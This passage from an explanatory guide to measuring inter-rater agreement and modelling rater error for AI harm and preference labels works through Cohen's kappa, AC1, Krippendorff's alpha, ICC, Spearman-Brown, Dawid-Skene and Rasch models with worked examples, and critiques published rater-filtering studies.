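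We can check their objection using Ana and Ben's labels. If Ben stops reading and marks all 100 replies safe, he agrees with Ana on 94 of them. AC1 rises from 0.91 to 0.94, while kappa drops to 0. If both keep reading and each marks six replies as harmful, but never the same one, AC1 is still 0.86, the lowest value possible with six harmful labels each.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a simulation by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa. They recommend AC1 for small samples with a rare label. AC1 may be more stable partly because it can vary only within a narrow range.

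A kappa of 0 is also easy to misread. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models. This happens whenever only one rater uses a single label throughout, because Po then equals Pe. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed on all 14 models, which can't be right. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1, unless both raters used only one label, in which case the formula gives 0 / 0 and kappa is undefined.

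*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, had the same problem when one annotator never used the rarer label. The researchers interpret the high AC1 values as strong reliability. They may be right about the common label, but we can't tell from labels like these whether two people would recognize the same rare cases.

Kappa's fall may also reflect a real difficulty. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with a 2002 statement by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve on any measure when the subjects are much alike. An example with invented error rates supports their claim. Suppose each rater independently marks as harmful 90% of truly harmful replies and 5% of truly safe ones.

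| Truly harmful replies | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | "Harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 95% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.88 | 49% |

The raters are equally skilled in both rows, so the lower kappa does not indicate worse training. But when harm is rare, about half of the replies a rater marks harmful are safe, because there are so many safe replies to mislabel. Kappa falls as the harmful labels become less useful, while AC1 rises. Kappa is therefore the better warning when harm is rare, and agreement on the harmful class is even easier to interpret. AC1 can be reported alongside them, but on its own it can hide a rater who never marks a reply harmful.

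### Ordered scales

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a four-point harm scale, "completely safe" against "uncertain safe" counts as much as "completely safe" against "completely harmful". Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected from unrelated labels)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two labels. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so labels three steps apart receive nine times the penalty of adjacent labels.

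The choice of weights for kappa can change the result a lot. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reprinted the judgments of two neurologists who had sorted 149 patients into four categories: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed exactly on 64 patients, or 43%. For the same judgments, kappa is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. No single coefficient would show that one neurologist called 56% of the patients certain cases and the other called 30% certain.

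Quadratic weights suit a scale on which one step hardly matters. In the geospatial study, two raters' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912 for one dimension because every disagreement was between neighboring levels. With harm labels, one step can decide whether the user sees a reply. This happens if a filter blocks everything from "uncertain harmful" upward and the raters disagree between "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful". The collector should then also sort the labels into "blocked" and "allowed" and calculate plain kappa on those two categories.

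### More raters and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, who needn't be the same people for every reply. For a reply with n raters, of whom n1 chose the first label, n2 the second and so on, agreement is the share of pairs of raters who match:

Pi = [n1(n1 − 1) + n2(n2 − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)]

When three raters split two to one on a reply, Pi is 2 × 1 / (3 × 2), or one matching pair in three. Averaging Pi over all replies gives Po. Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the labels, pooled across raters.

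Suppose a third rater joins Ana and Ben on a new set of 100 replies. All three call 90 safe and 2 harmful, and on each of the other 8, only one rater says "harmful". Po is (92 + 8/3) / 100 = 0.947. Since 14 of the 300 labels are "harmful", Pe is 0.911, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.40.

The standard formula needs the same number of labels for every reply, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, points out. Large projects rarely manage that, because raters skip items or leave. Krippendorff's alpha handles such gaps. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

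alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average difference between two labels for the same reply, and De is the average difference between two labels picked at random from all the labels. For yes/no labels, the difference is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. For Ana and Ben's mostly safe replies, Do is 8 / 100 = 0.08. Their 200 labels include 12 "harmful" and 188 "safe", so De is 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.113, and alpha is 0.29.

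Alpha usually uses the squared difference between numeric scores, and it uses another measure of difference for ordered grades. The calculation can include replies with different numbers of labels, but it excludes those with only one. Missing labels can still matter, because if raters skip the most disturbing replies, alpha describes their agreement only on the rest.

For two raters and complete labels, the formulas in AgreeStat's chapter show that alpha follows Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools both raters' labels before calculating Pe. James writes that alpha equals Cohen's kappa in this case, but the two differ unless the two raters use each label at the same rate. Suppose all eight disagreements go the same way, so that Ana marks 2 replies harmful and Ben marks 10. Alpha stays at 0.29 and Cohen's kappa rises slightly to 0.31, although Ben is now stricter than Ana. A collector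 should therefore always check how often each rater uses each label.

### Numeric scores

For ratings such as 1 to 100 for helpfulness, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variation between replies / (variation between replies + variation between raters + remaining error)

Suppose a strict rater gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient one gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, because both raters put the replies in the same order and the same distances apart. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77, because the constant one-point gap lowers it. The ICC for consistency is 1, because its formula leaves out the variation between raters.

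Absolute agreement is the right measure if a fixed cutoff will turn scores into decisions. With a cutoff of 4, the strict rater passes one of these replies and the lenient rater passes two. Consistency is enough if the collector only needs the order of the replies, or first subtracts each rater's average from their scores.

James labels the standard ICC variants with two numbers. In ICC(1,·), each item has its own random set of raters. In ICC(2,·), the same raters score every item and represent a larger group, and the measure is absolute agreement. In ICC(3,·), the same raters score every item but are the only raters of interest, and the measure is consistency. The second number is 1 for the reliability of a single rater's score and k for the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. If a paper reports only "ICC = 0.80", readers can't tell which of the six variants it used.

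The ICC also depends on which replies the collector chose. If all of them are about equally good, there is little variation between replies, and even small errors make the ICC low. Landis and Koch describe kappa as directly analogous to the ICC, which helps explain why kappa drops when nearly every reply is safe.

### How reliability grows with the number of raters

Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their individual error. Suppose the variance between replies is 4 and all other variance in one rater's scores is 9. One rater's reliability is then 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. If nine raters err independently, averaging their scores reduces the 9 to 1, and reliability rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.

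The Spearman–Brown formula does the same calculation without the variances. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To go the other way, from the reliability R of an average back to one rater:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

With nine raters and R = 0.80, that is 0.80 / (9 − 8 × 0.80) = 0.80 / 2.60 = 0.31.

| Raters averaged | Reliability |
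|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

The first eight extra raters raise reliability by 0.49, and the next twelve raise it by only 0.10. In the comparison of text and speech by Broukhim and colleagues, the measured reliability was 0.312 for one listener and 0.806 for the average of about nine, which matches the Spearman–Brown prediction.

A dataset can therefore seem more reliable than it is if the reported reliability is for an average of several people's ratings. If nine people rated each reply in a test sample but only one person labels each reply in the training data, the single-rater reliability of 0.31 applies to the training data.

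The formula requires raters' errors to be independent, so a high value doesn't rule out a bias that all raters share. It applies to averaged scores, not to majority votes on yes/no labels.

### How certain is the coefficient?

In Ana and Ben's mostly safe set, only ten replies got a "harmful" label from anyone, so nearly all the evidence about harm comes from those ten. The kappa of 0.29 is therefore imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.65 under the standard formula for large samples. For the half-harmful set, which has the same number of replies and disagreements, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. Narrowing the first interval to ±0.1 would take about 1,300 replies with the same low rate of harm.

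A more flexible method is resampling, or the bootstrap. A program draws 100 replies at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. About 13% of the new sets contain neither of the two replies that both raters called harmful, and kappa for those sets is zero or negative.

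Resampling replies shows how much the agreement figure might change with other replies and the same raters. Broukhim and colleagues did this for a single listener and got an interval of 0.229 to 0.378. That interval doesn't cover the chance that other raters would agree more or less. If one of 20 raters is careless, that person's ratings are in every resample, so the interval doesn't include how agreement might differ had someone else been hired.

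To cover that, the program has to draw raters as well, keeping each rater's labels together. If it draws the same rater twice, it should not compare that rater with themselves, because that would inflate agreement. This method fails with only two raters, since half the draws contain the same rater twice and leave no pair to compare. Ana and Ben's interval therefore applies only to the two of them, however many replies they label.

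### Why figures from different studies don't compare

The mix of items changes a coefficient even when the raters stay the same, as the example with 50% and 5% harmful replies showed. Published figures vary for the same reason. In a side task in *Paved with True Intents*, two people checked whether a model had described users' intentions faithfully. They agreed on 80% of 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.60. Ana and Ben agreed more often (92%) but had a kappa of only 0.29.

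Data collectors often add suspicious items to a sample so that it contains enough harm to study. They then need to weight the results to match normal traffic. For each category, Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 ChatGPT conversations that an automated system had flagged and 1,000 that it hadn't, then weighted each group by its share of real traffic. If raters disagreed on 20% of the flagged conversations and 0.5% of the others, the sample of 1,200 would contain 45 disagreements, or 37.5 per 1,000. If the system flagged only 2% of real traffic, the weighted rate would be 8.9 per 1,000.

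Disagreements per 1,000 conversations are an alternative to kappa. Companies can use this figure easily because it is the number of conversations two labelers would treat differently. But it also falls when harm is rare, so it should be reported with the share of harmful labels.

The response format also affects measured agreement. From the same listeners, Broukhim and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.315 for scores on the 100-point scale, 0.157 for choices treated as ordered (first reply, tie, second reply) and 0.010 for choices treated as unordered. They attribute the near-zero figure to their design, which varied the order of the replies between raters, so two people who preferred the same reply could give opposite labels. Anyone who randomizes the order has to convert "first" and "second" back into the actual replies before measuring agreement.

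Ties give researchers even more freedom. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of replies. They choose the same winner in 50 and opposite winners in 10, both call a tie in 10, and only one calls a tie in 30. If wins divide evenly between the replies and both raters call ties equally often, the results are:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer and must match | 60% | 0.39 |
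| Half credit when only one rater calls a tie | 75% | 0.47 |
| Ties broken at random | 70% | 0.40 |
| Pairs with any tie left out | 83% | 0.67 |

Each of these ways of handling ties is valid, but they measure different things. Agreement calculated without ties shows how often raters contradict each other, which is useful for comparisons with a clear winner. Including ties shows whether raters see the same differences. In *WebDevJudge*, agreement between experts working without a rubric was far higher with ties excluded. Switching methods can therefore make a study's labels look more reliable even if the labels themselves haven't changed.

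### The customary thresholds

Most papers interpret kappa with the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. A value below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their example of the two neurologists. The divisions weren't derived from any study of how much agreement a task needs. On this scale, the neurologists' agreement is "fair" with plain kappa and "moderate" with quadratic weights.

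Klaus Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers classify material such as newspaper articles and broadcasts. He asked for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepted values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are also conventions, and he held that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

Other scales use different cutoffs. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* presents the Fleiss and Altman scales alongside Landis and Koch's. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "good" on Altman's and "excellent" on Fleiss's, but it is below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80.

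A more serious objection in the same chapter is that the scales ignore how uncertain the coefficient is. A value of 0.50 counts as "moderate" whether it comes from 25 items or 10, but with 10 items, two raters and two labels, it isn't significantly different from zero. Ana and Ben's 0.29 is "fair", but its interval runs from "poor" to "substantial", covering five of the scale's six labels.

The scales also don't transfer between coefficients. Vach and Gerke warn against using Landis and Koch's scale for AC1, which is nearly always higher than kappa when raters use the labels about equally often. In the example where Ben marks everything safe without reading, his AC1 with Ana would count as "almost perfect" agreement on that scale.

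How much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for, according to the teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. A test set for a safety filter, for instance, needs agreement on the harmful replies. James describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace fixed cutoffs with benchmarks based on replication. In practice, a collector can have a second group repeat the labeling and compare the results, which at least holds the items and the format constant.

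### What to report

A single coefficient leaves readers unable to check any of this. James cites a review of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, who found that many papers report kappa-type coefficients without accounting for rare labels, sample size or the raters' expertise. A useful report contains:

- the number of items, how the collector chose them and any weighting
- the number of raters, who they were, how many labeled each item and whether they worked independently
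- the question and answer options, including whether raters could call a tie
- the counts behind the coefficient, such as Ana and Ben's table, or the individual labels
- percent agreement, agreement on each label, and a chance-corrected coefficient with its exact name and any weights
- a confidence interval, and whether it comes from resampling items, raters or both
- how the calculation treated ties, skipped items and missing labels
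- for scores, whether the reliability belongs to one rater or an average, and of how many
- what the disagreements were about, and how the labels compare with some outside check

Agreement should be measured before raters discuss their labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* does this, and has the annotators settle their differences afterwards. Labels collected after a discussion will agree almost perfectly, but that shows only that the raters reached a compromise.

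For Ana and Ben, the report could be short:

Two trained raters independently labeled every reply in a random sample of 100 from one week's traffic as safe or harmful. They agreed that 90 were safe and 2 were harmful, and each marked 4 replies harmful that the other marked safe. Agreement was 92% overall and 33% on the harmful label. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.65, for these two raters only). Five of the eight disagreements concerned warnings about household chemicals, which the rubric doesn't mention. We have not yet compared the labels with an expert's.

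## Estimating rater error and the likely true label

Ana and Ben disagreed on eight of 100 replies, and their labels gave a kappa of 0.29. If Ana was right about all eight, six of the replies were harmful and Ben missed four of them. The reverse is true if Ben was right. Kappa is the same in both cases, and it wouldn't change if both raters were wrong about the two replies they agreed were harmful. To find out who is wrong, a collector needs known answers, the same raters' labels from another day, or enough raters to estimate each one's errors from the pattern of votes.

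### Gold items

A collector who mixes gold items into the ordinary work can measure how often each rater agrees with the experts' labels. For harm labels, a rater who marks everything safe can go unnoticed if the collector checks only overall accuracy, so the collector should count separately the harmful items each rater catches and the safe items each rater wrongly flags.

Both counts need enough items. This table gives 95% intervals for a rater who catches 80% of the harmful gold items. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small counts.

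| Harmful gold items | Caught | Interval for the rater's true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Ten harmful gold items (items whose correct label is known) are too few to distinguish a rater who catches half of all harm from one who catches nearly all of it. About 50 harmful items and 50 safe ones give a usable interval for the rater's error rates. If 10% of traffic is harmful, a rater would have to label about 500 randomly sampled gold items to see 50 harmful ones, so it is better to select gold items by label. Many raters won't stay long enough to label even 100. A low score for one of these raters is a reason to check their other labels, but not to dismiss the rater.

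Gold items should include the kinds of hard cases found in the real task, because only raters who click at random will fail easy ones. At least two experts should label each item independently, with time to look things up, and the collector should leave out any item they disagree on. Raters who stay for weeks may start to recognize the gold items, so the collector should replace them occasionally.

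Experts can also get gold labels wrong, and raters' answers can reveal these errors. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, picked example comments for each level of a scale that runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Crowdworkers then rated each example between 500 and 1,200 times. Some examples fit better one level up or down, and the ratings barely separated two pairs of neighboring levels. When most raters disagree with a gold label, it is worth having experts recheck it.

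The larger risk is that raters can score higher on gold items by sharing the expert's opinions. Suppose 20 of 100 gold items are warnings about mixing cleaning products, which the expert considers harmful. A careful rater who disagrees about the warnings but gets everything else right scores 80. A careless rater who shares the expert's view but makes random mistakes on 15 items scores 85, so a collector who keeps the higher scorer would keep the less careful rater. As with training, this is acceptable if the labels should follow a written policy. If the labels should record what people find harmful, gold items should cover only checkable facts and extreme cases.

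Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They fixed only the two ends of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders at 100. Raters used their own values to place prompts in between, so researchers could not have used gold labels to show that a rater was wrong about those prompts.

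### Repeated items

A collector can also estimate rater error without an expert by showing raters the same item twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. For questions from their own ChatGPT history, people compared a reply that used stored facts about them with one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

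| First answer | Chose the same reply again | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

In this table, people repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones, which makes sense, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. I calculated the intervals from the counts as if the comparisons were independent, but only ten people supplied all the answers, so the intervals are too narrow.

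People who didn't repeat a choice either reversed it or answered "about the same", as they did in 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. Someone who called ties that often and otherwise picked at random would repeat a choice 41% of the time. People repeated "slightly better" choices more often than that, so those labels probably contain some real preference, but the interval for their repeat rate extends down to 41%.

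Repeat agreement also limits how well any model can predict the labels. Suppose a rater has a settled choice for each pair and gives it with probability c on each occasion, independently. The two labels match if both or neither record the settled choice:

repeat agreement = c² + (1 − c)²

Ignoring ties, 68% agreement between raters implies that c, the chance that a rater picks the settled choice, is 0.80, since 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. For "much better" labels c is about 0.85, and for "slightly better" labels about 0.71. A reward model that always predicted the settled choice would therefore match only about 85% of the "much better" labels. The paper's model, trained and tested on such labels, matched 72.8%, so it fell about 12 points short of the achievable maximum, rather than 27.

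The researchers dropped the "slightly better" labels as too unstable, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons with a winner. That is defensible for a test set, but it may waste information in training, because a label that is right 71% of the time is still useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were worth keeping.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, if possible in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeated binary items, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency runs from 48% to 85%, so they could be answering at random or fairly consistently. With 100 repeats and the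 same 70% agreement, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%.

### Estimating errors without known answers

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates raters' error rates and the true labels together, without gold items or repeats. It relies on the fact that raters who are usually right tend to agree with one another. For safe and harmful labels, the steps are:

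1. Give each reply a provisional probability of being harmful, such as the share of its raters who voted "harmful".
2. Treat those probabilities as the truth. From them, calculate the overall share of harmful replies, how much of the harm each rater catches, and how many safe replies each rater wrongly flags.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

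Suppose step 2 has put the share of harmful replies at 10% and has produced these rates for three raters:

| Rater | Catches | Wrongly flags | A "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of harm by | A "safe" vote multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
| Elif | 70% | 10% | 7 | 0.33 |
| Farid | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |

Dana and Elif vote "harmful" on a reply, and Farid votes "safe". Step 3 compares how likely these votes are under each possible truth:

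- The reply is harmful and they vote this way: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.0224
- The reply is safe and they vote this way: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.00405
- Probability of harm = 0.0224 / (0.0224 + 0.00405) = 0.85

If only Dana votes "harmful", the two products are 0.0096 and 0.03645, and the probability is 0.21. The same calculation works for every other pattern of votes.

| Who votes "harmful" | Probability of harm |
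|---|---|
| All three | 0.99 |
| Dana and Elif | 0.85 |
| Dana and Farid | 0.78 |
| Elif and Farid | 0.50 |
| Dana only | 0.21 |
| Nobody | 0.003 |

A majority vote treats all three two-to-one splits alike, but the Dawid–Skene model gives them probabilities between 0.50 and 0.85. The model weights Dana's vote more heavily because she rarely flags a safe reply.

In the next round, the reply on which Dana and Elif outvoted Farid counts as 0.85 of a harmful reply and 0.15 of a safe one. Farid's "safe" vote adds 0.85 of a miss to his record and 0.15 of a correct answer. Summing these fractions over all replies gives each rater's new rates.

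The probability that a reply is harmful also depends on how common harmful replies are. If only 1% of replies were harmful, the same votes from the same raters would give a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.85. A collector who has added suspicious replies to the sample must therefore recalculate using the share of harmful replies in real traffic before applying the results there.

The method assumes that each reply has one true label, and that each rater has one catch rate for all harmful replies, however subtle, and one false-alarm rate for all safe ones. Raters must also be better than chance overall, or the calculation can swap the "harmful" and "safe" labels. Among replies with the same true label, one rater's mistakes must be independent of another's.

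### When raters share a bias

The assumption that raters make mistakes independently causes the most trouble. If Elif votes "harmful" on replies about bleach whenever Dana does, her vote adds no information to Dana's. Leaving it out lowers the probability of harm from 0.85 to 0.44, which changes the verdict from harmful to safe.

When raters share a bias, the method can also attribute errors to the wrong rater. Suppose three new raters label 1,000 replies, of which 100 give instructions for making toxic gas, 200 warn against making it by accident, and 700 don't mention it. Under the rubric, warnings are safe. Two raters have forgotten this and flag both the instructions and the warnings, while the third correctly flags only the instructions.

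The method wrongly concludes that 300 replies are harmful, that the first two raters are always right, and that the third misses two thirds of the harmful replies, because this explanation fits the votes perfectly. In fact, the third rater made no mistakes, and the first two both wrongly flagged the same 200 of the 900 safe replies. This true explanation fits the votes badly because, if the two raters had made these errors independently, they would both have flagged the same safe reply only about 44 times.

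Gold items would expose this. If 20 of the warnings have fixed "safe" labels, the collector will see two raters get all of them wrong. Those 20 labels don't correct the other 180, because the model has no information about which replies are warnings. The collector has to remind the raters of the exception and have them relabel the affected replies.

### Separating a rater's strictness from an item's severity

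When a rater has a low threshold for calling something harmful, Dawid–Skene counts the extra "harmful" votes as errors. Kennedy and colleagues instead used a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's threshold and removes its influence from the scores. The model comes from educational testing, where examiners differ in how generously they mark.

Kennedy and colleagues collected about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and more than 10,000 online workers rated them. Instead of asking only "is this hate speech?", they asked ten questions, from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Most had five possible answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model describes the choice between an answer k and the next milder answer:

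ln(P(answer k) / P(next milder answer)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − height of step k

A question is "difficult" if only very hateful comments get a high answer. The genocide question was the most difficult, at 3.11, and the general sentiment question was the easiest, at −2.62. The researchers call a rater's threshold "severity". In this formula, a "severe" rater is less likely to rate a comment as hateful, just as a severe examiner is less likely to give high marks.

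If a yes/no question has a difficulty and step height of 0 and a comment has a hatefulness of 1, a rater with a threshold of 0 says yes with a probability of 73%, and a rater with a threshold of 2 says yes with a probability of 27%. The model therefore predicts that these two raters will often disagree. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters don't need to agree with one another, as long as each applies a personal threshold consistently. They removed the raters whose answers fitted the model worst.

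The model can distinguish a strict rater from a hateful batch of comments only if the raters' work overlaps. If Ana labels Monday's comments and Ben labels Tuesday's, Monday's scores could be higher because the comments were more hateful or because Ana is stricter. In the study, each worker rated 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments that three other workers also rated, and six were reference comments from different levels of the scale. This overlap connected all the workers in one network, with at most six links between any two points.

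The comment scores and the estimates of the raters' thresholds both had a reliability of 0.94. As with an intraclass correlation, this doesn't mean that raters agreed 94% of the time. The figure for comments is also higher than it would otherwise be because the researchers deliberately sampled from the whole scale. They expect a model that accounts for correlations between one worker's answers about the same comment to give a more accurate estimate. For instance, the answers on violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

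Giving each rater a single threshold is also a simplification, because someone may be quick to see racism but slow to see sexism. Kennedy and colleagues left tests for such patterns to later work. The model also cannot detect a bias that all raters share, such as an overreaction to swearing.

Subtracting thresholds applies the same correction to a rater who sincerely thinks that milder comments count as hate and to one who misunderstood the answer options. The resulting scores describe how hateful a comment would seem to a typical rater in the study, rather than to the individuals who rated it.

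### Do some answers reflect no preference at all?

Dawid–Skene and Rasch models assume that each answer carries information about a true label or a position on a scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on public opinion, where Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

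Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where the rater has no real preference, from "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer could be read as balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time. Labels based on constructed preferences carry some information. The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because no method of combining them can recover a preference the rater didn't have.

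Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies in their own conversations. In 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges (19.9%), the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs matched exactly in both prompt and reply, and a different reply can deserve a different score.

In 44 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They had selected these cases because the scores conflicted so, as they acknowledge, the 57% share of non-attitudes does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

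The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They counted all 18 contradictions over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They cite the close link between content and category as support for their scheme, but their own rules made that link likely. Bored raters could have given the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, but a person can pass such a check and still not read the reply to a greeting.

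The researchers also searched PluriHarms for similar prompts and judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one reactor request at 100 and the other at 0.

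This is good evidence that wording affects ratings, but it doesn't show that the raters had no views. The two reactor requests also had different average ratings, 79.6 and 64.7. Only the first request mentions "ignoring alarms", and many raters may have thought that request was worse. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Results from Li and colleagues count against the strongest version of the claim. They had GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Its predictions were off by an average of 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings of the other 100 prompts as examples, and by 19.6 points when it was given the person's own ratings instead. Random answers to one set of prompts couldn't help predict the same person's answers to another set. Some of the improvement may come from habits such as favoring the ends of the scale, but most people's ratings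 must contain something stable.

### Does the filter remove sincere views?

Ghafouri and colleagues then used PluriHarms to see what happens without the inconsistent raters. No one had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed an indirect measure. They had three language models sort the prompts into harm themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

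inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences and a low ratio as a sign of stable ones. But the prompts within a theme were meant to vary in harmfulness. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request from benign to clearly harmful, then favored the borderline ones. A rater with firm views should give such prompts different scores, as this invented example shows.

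| Rater | Scores for five prompts on child harm, mildest to worst | Variance in theme | Variance expected at random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each prompt | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Judges the topic | 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 | 10 | 800 | 0.01 |

Both raters might give the same scores a week later, yet the ratio suggests that the one who distinguished a mild prompt from a terrible one has no real preferences. The researchers' own statistical model also casts doubt on the ratio. Themes accounted for about half of the variation that the model splits between themes, raters and unexplained differences, while raters accounted for only 11%. The ratio seems to depend more on which prompts ended up in a theme than on who rated them.

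The example could also explain why the "consistent" half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Someone who reacts to the topic will rate even its mild prompts as harmful, which produces both a low ratio and a high average. The researchers present the difference as evidence that unstable raters are too permissive, but part of the difference might arise because the ratio counts people who judge by topic as consistent.

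The best-known result, that filtering changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, also needs correction. In the simulation, panels of five raters voted on each prompt, and a score of 50 separated safe from harmful. The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 prompts when they came only from the less consistent half. The published figure probably adds the two, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The paper's discussion also describes the filter as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the filter removed half of all raters.

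Some labels would have changed no matter which raters were removed. Nearly two thirds of the prompts came from the middle of the harm scale, where raters tend to disagree. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 would have the opposite majority more than a quarter of the time. Removing random halves of the raters would have shown how many of the 17 changes were due to inconsistency, but the researchers don't report such a test.

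The filter may remove people with unusual but sincere views. It doesn't remove raters at random, since the people it keeps see more harm. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted the ratio, so there is little sign that the filter singles out a demographic group. But people within any group can differ in how they judge harm, and the filter appears more likely to remove those who make fine distinctions between prompts. The study can't show how many of the removed raters were careless. Predicting a person's ratings from their other ratings, as Li and colleagues did, could help answer this. If the predictions are as accurate for the removed half as for the rest, the filter is discarding stable judgments.

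Until someone runs that test, repeating identical prompts is a safer way to decide which labels to remove. A rater who gives a prompt 20 when most people give it 80, and gives it 20 again a week later, has either an unusual view or a consistent misunderstanding. The collector can ask the rater why, or use a gold item to check whether the rater understands the relevant rule. A rater who says 20 and then 90 has given little information about that prompt, whatever the cause. Even then, it makes sense to remove the unstable labels before removing the rater, because someone who scores greetings at random may hold firm views about threats.

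## Combining labels when raters disagree

Showing raters the same item more than once reveals which labels they can't reproduce. Removing those labels still leaves some items on which consistent raters disagree. The collector has to turn these disagreements into something a model can learn from, and the right way to do that depends on what caused them.

### What people disagree about when they compare replies

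Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two public datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. For 12,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, they inferred preferences from raters' helpfulness scores. They called a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, 24% were diverging and kappa was 0.389.

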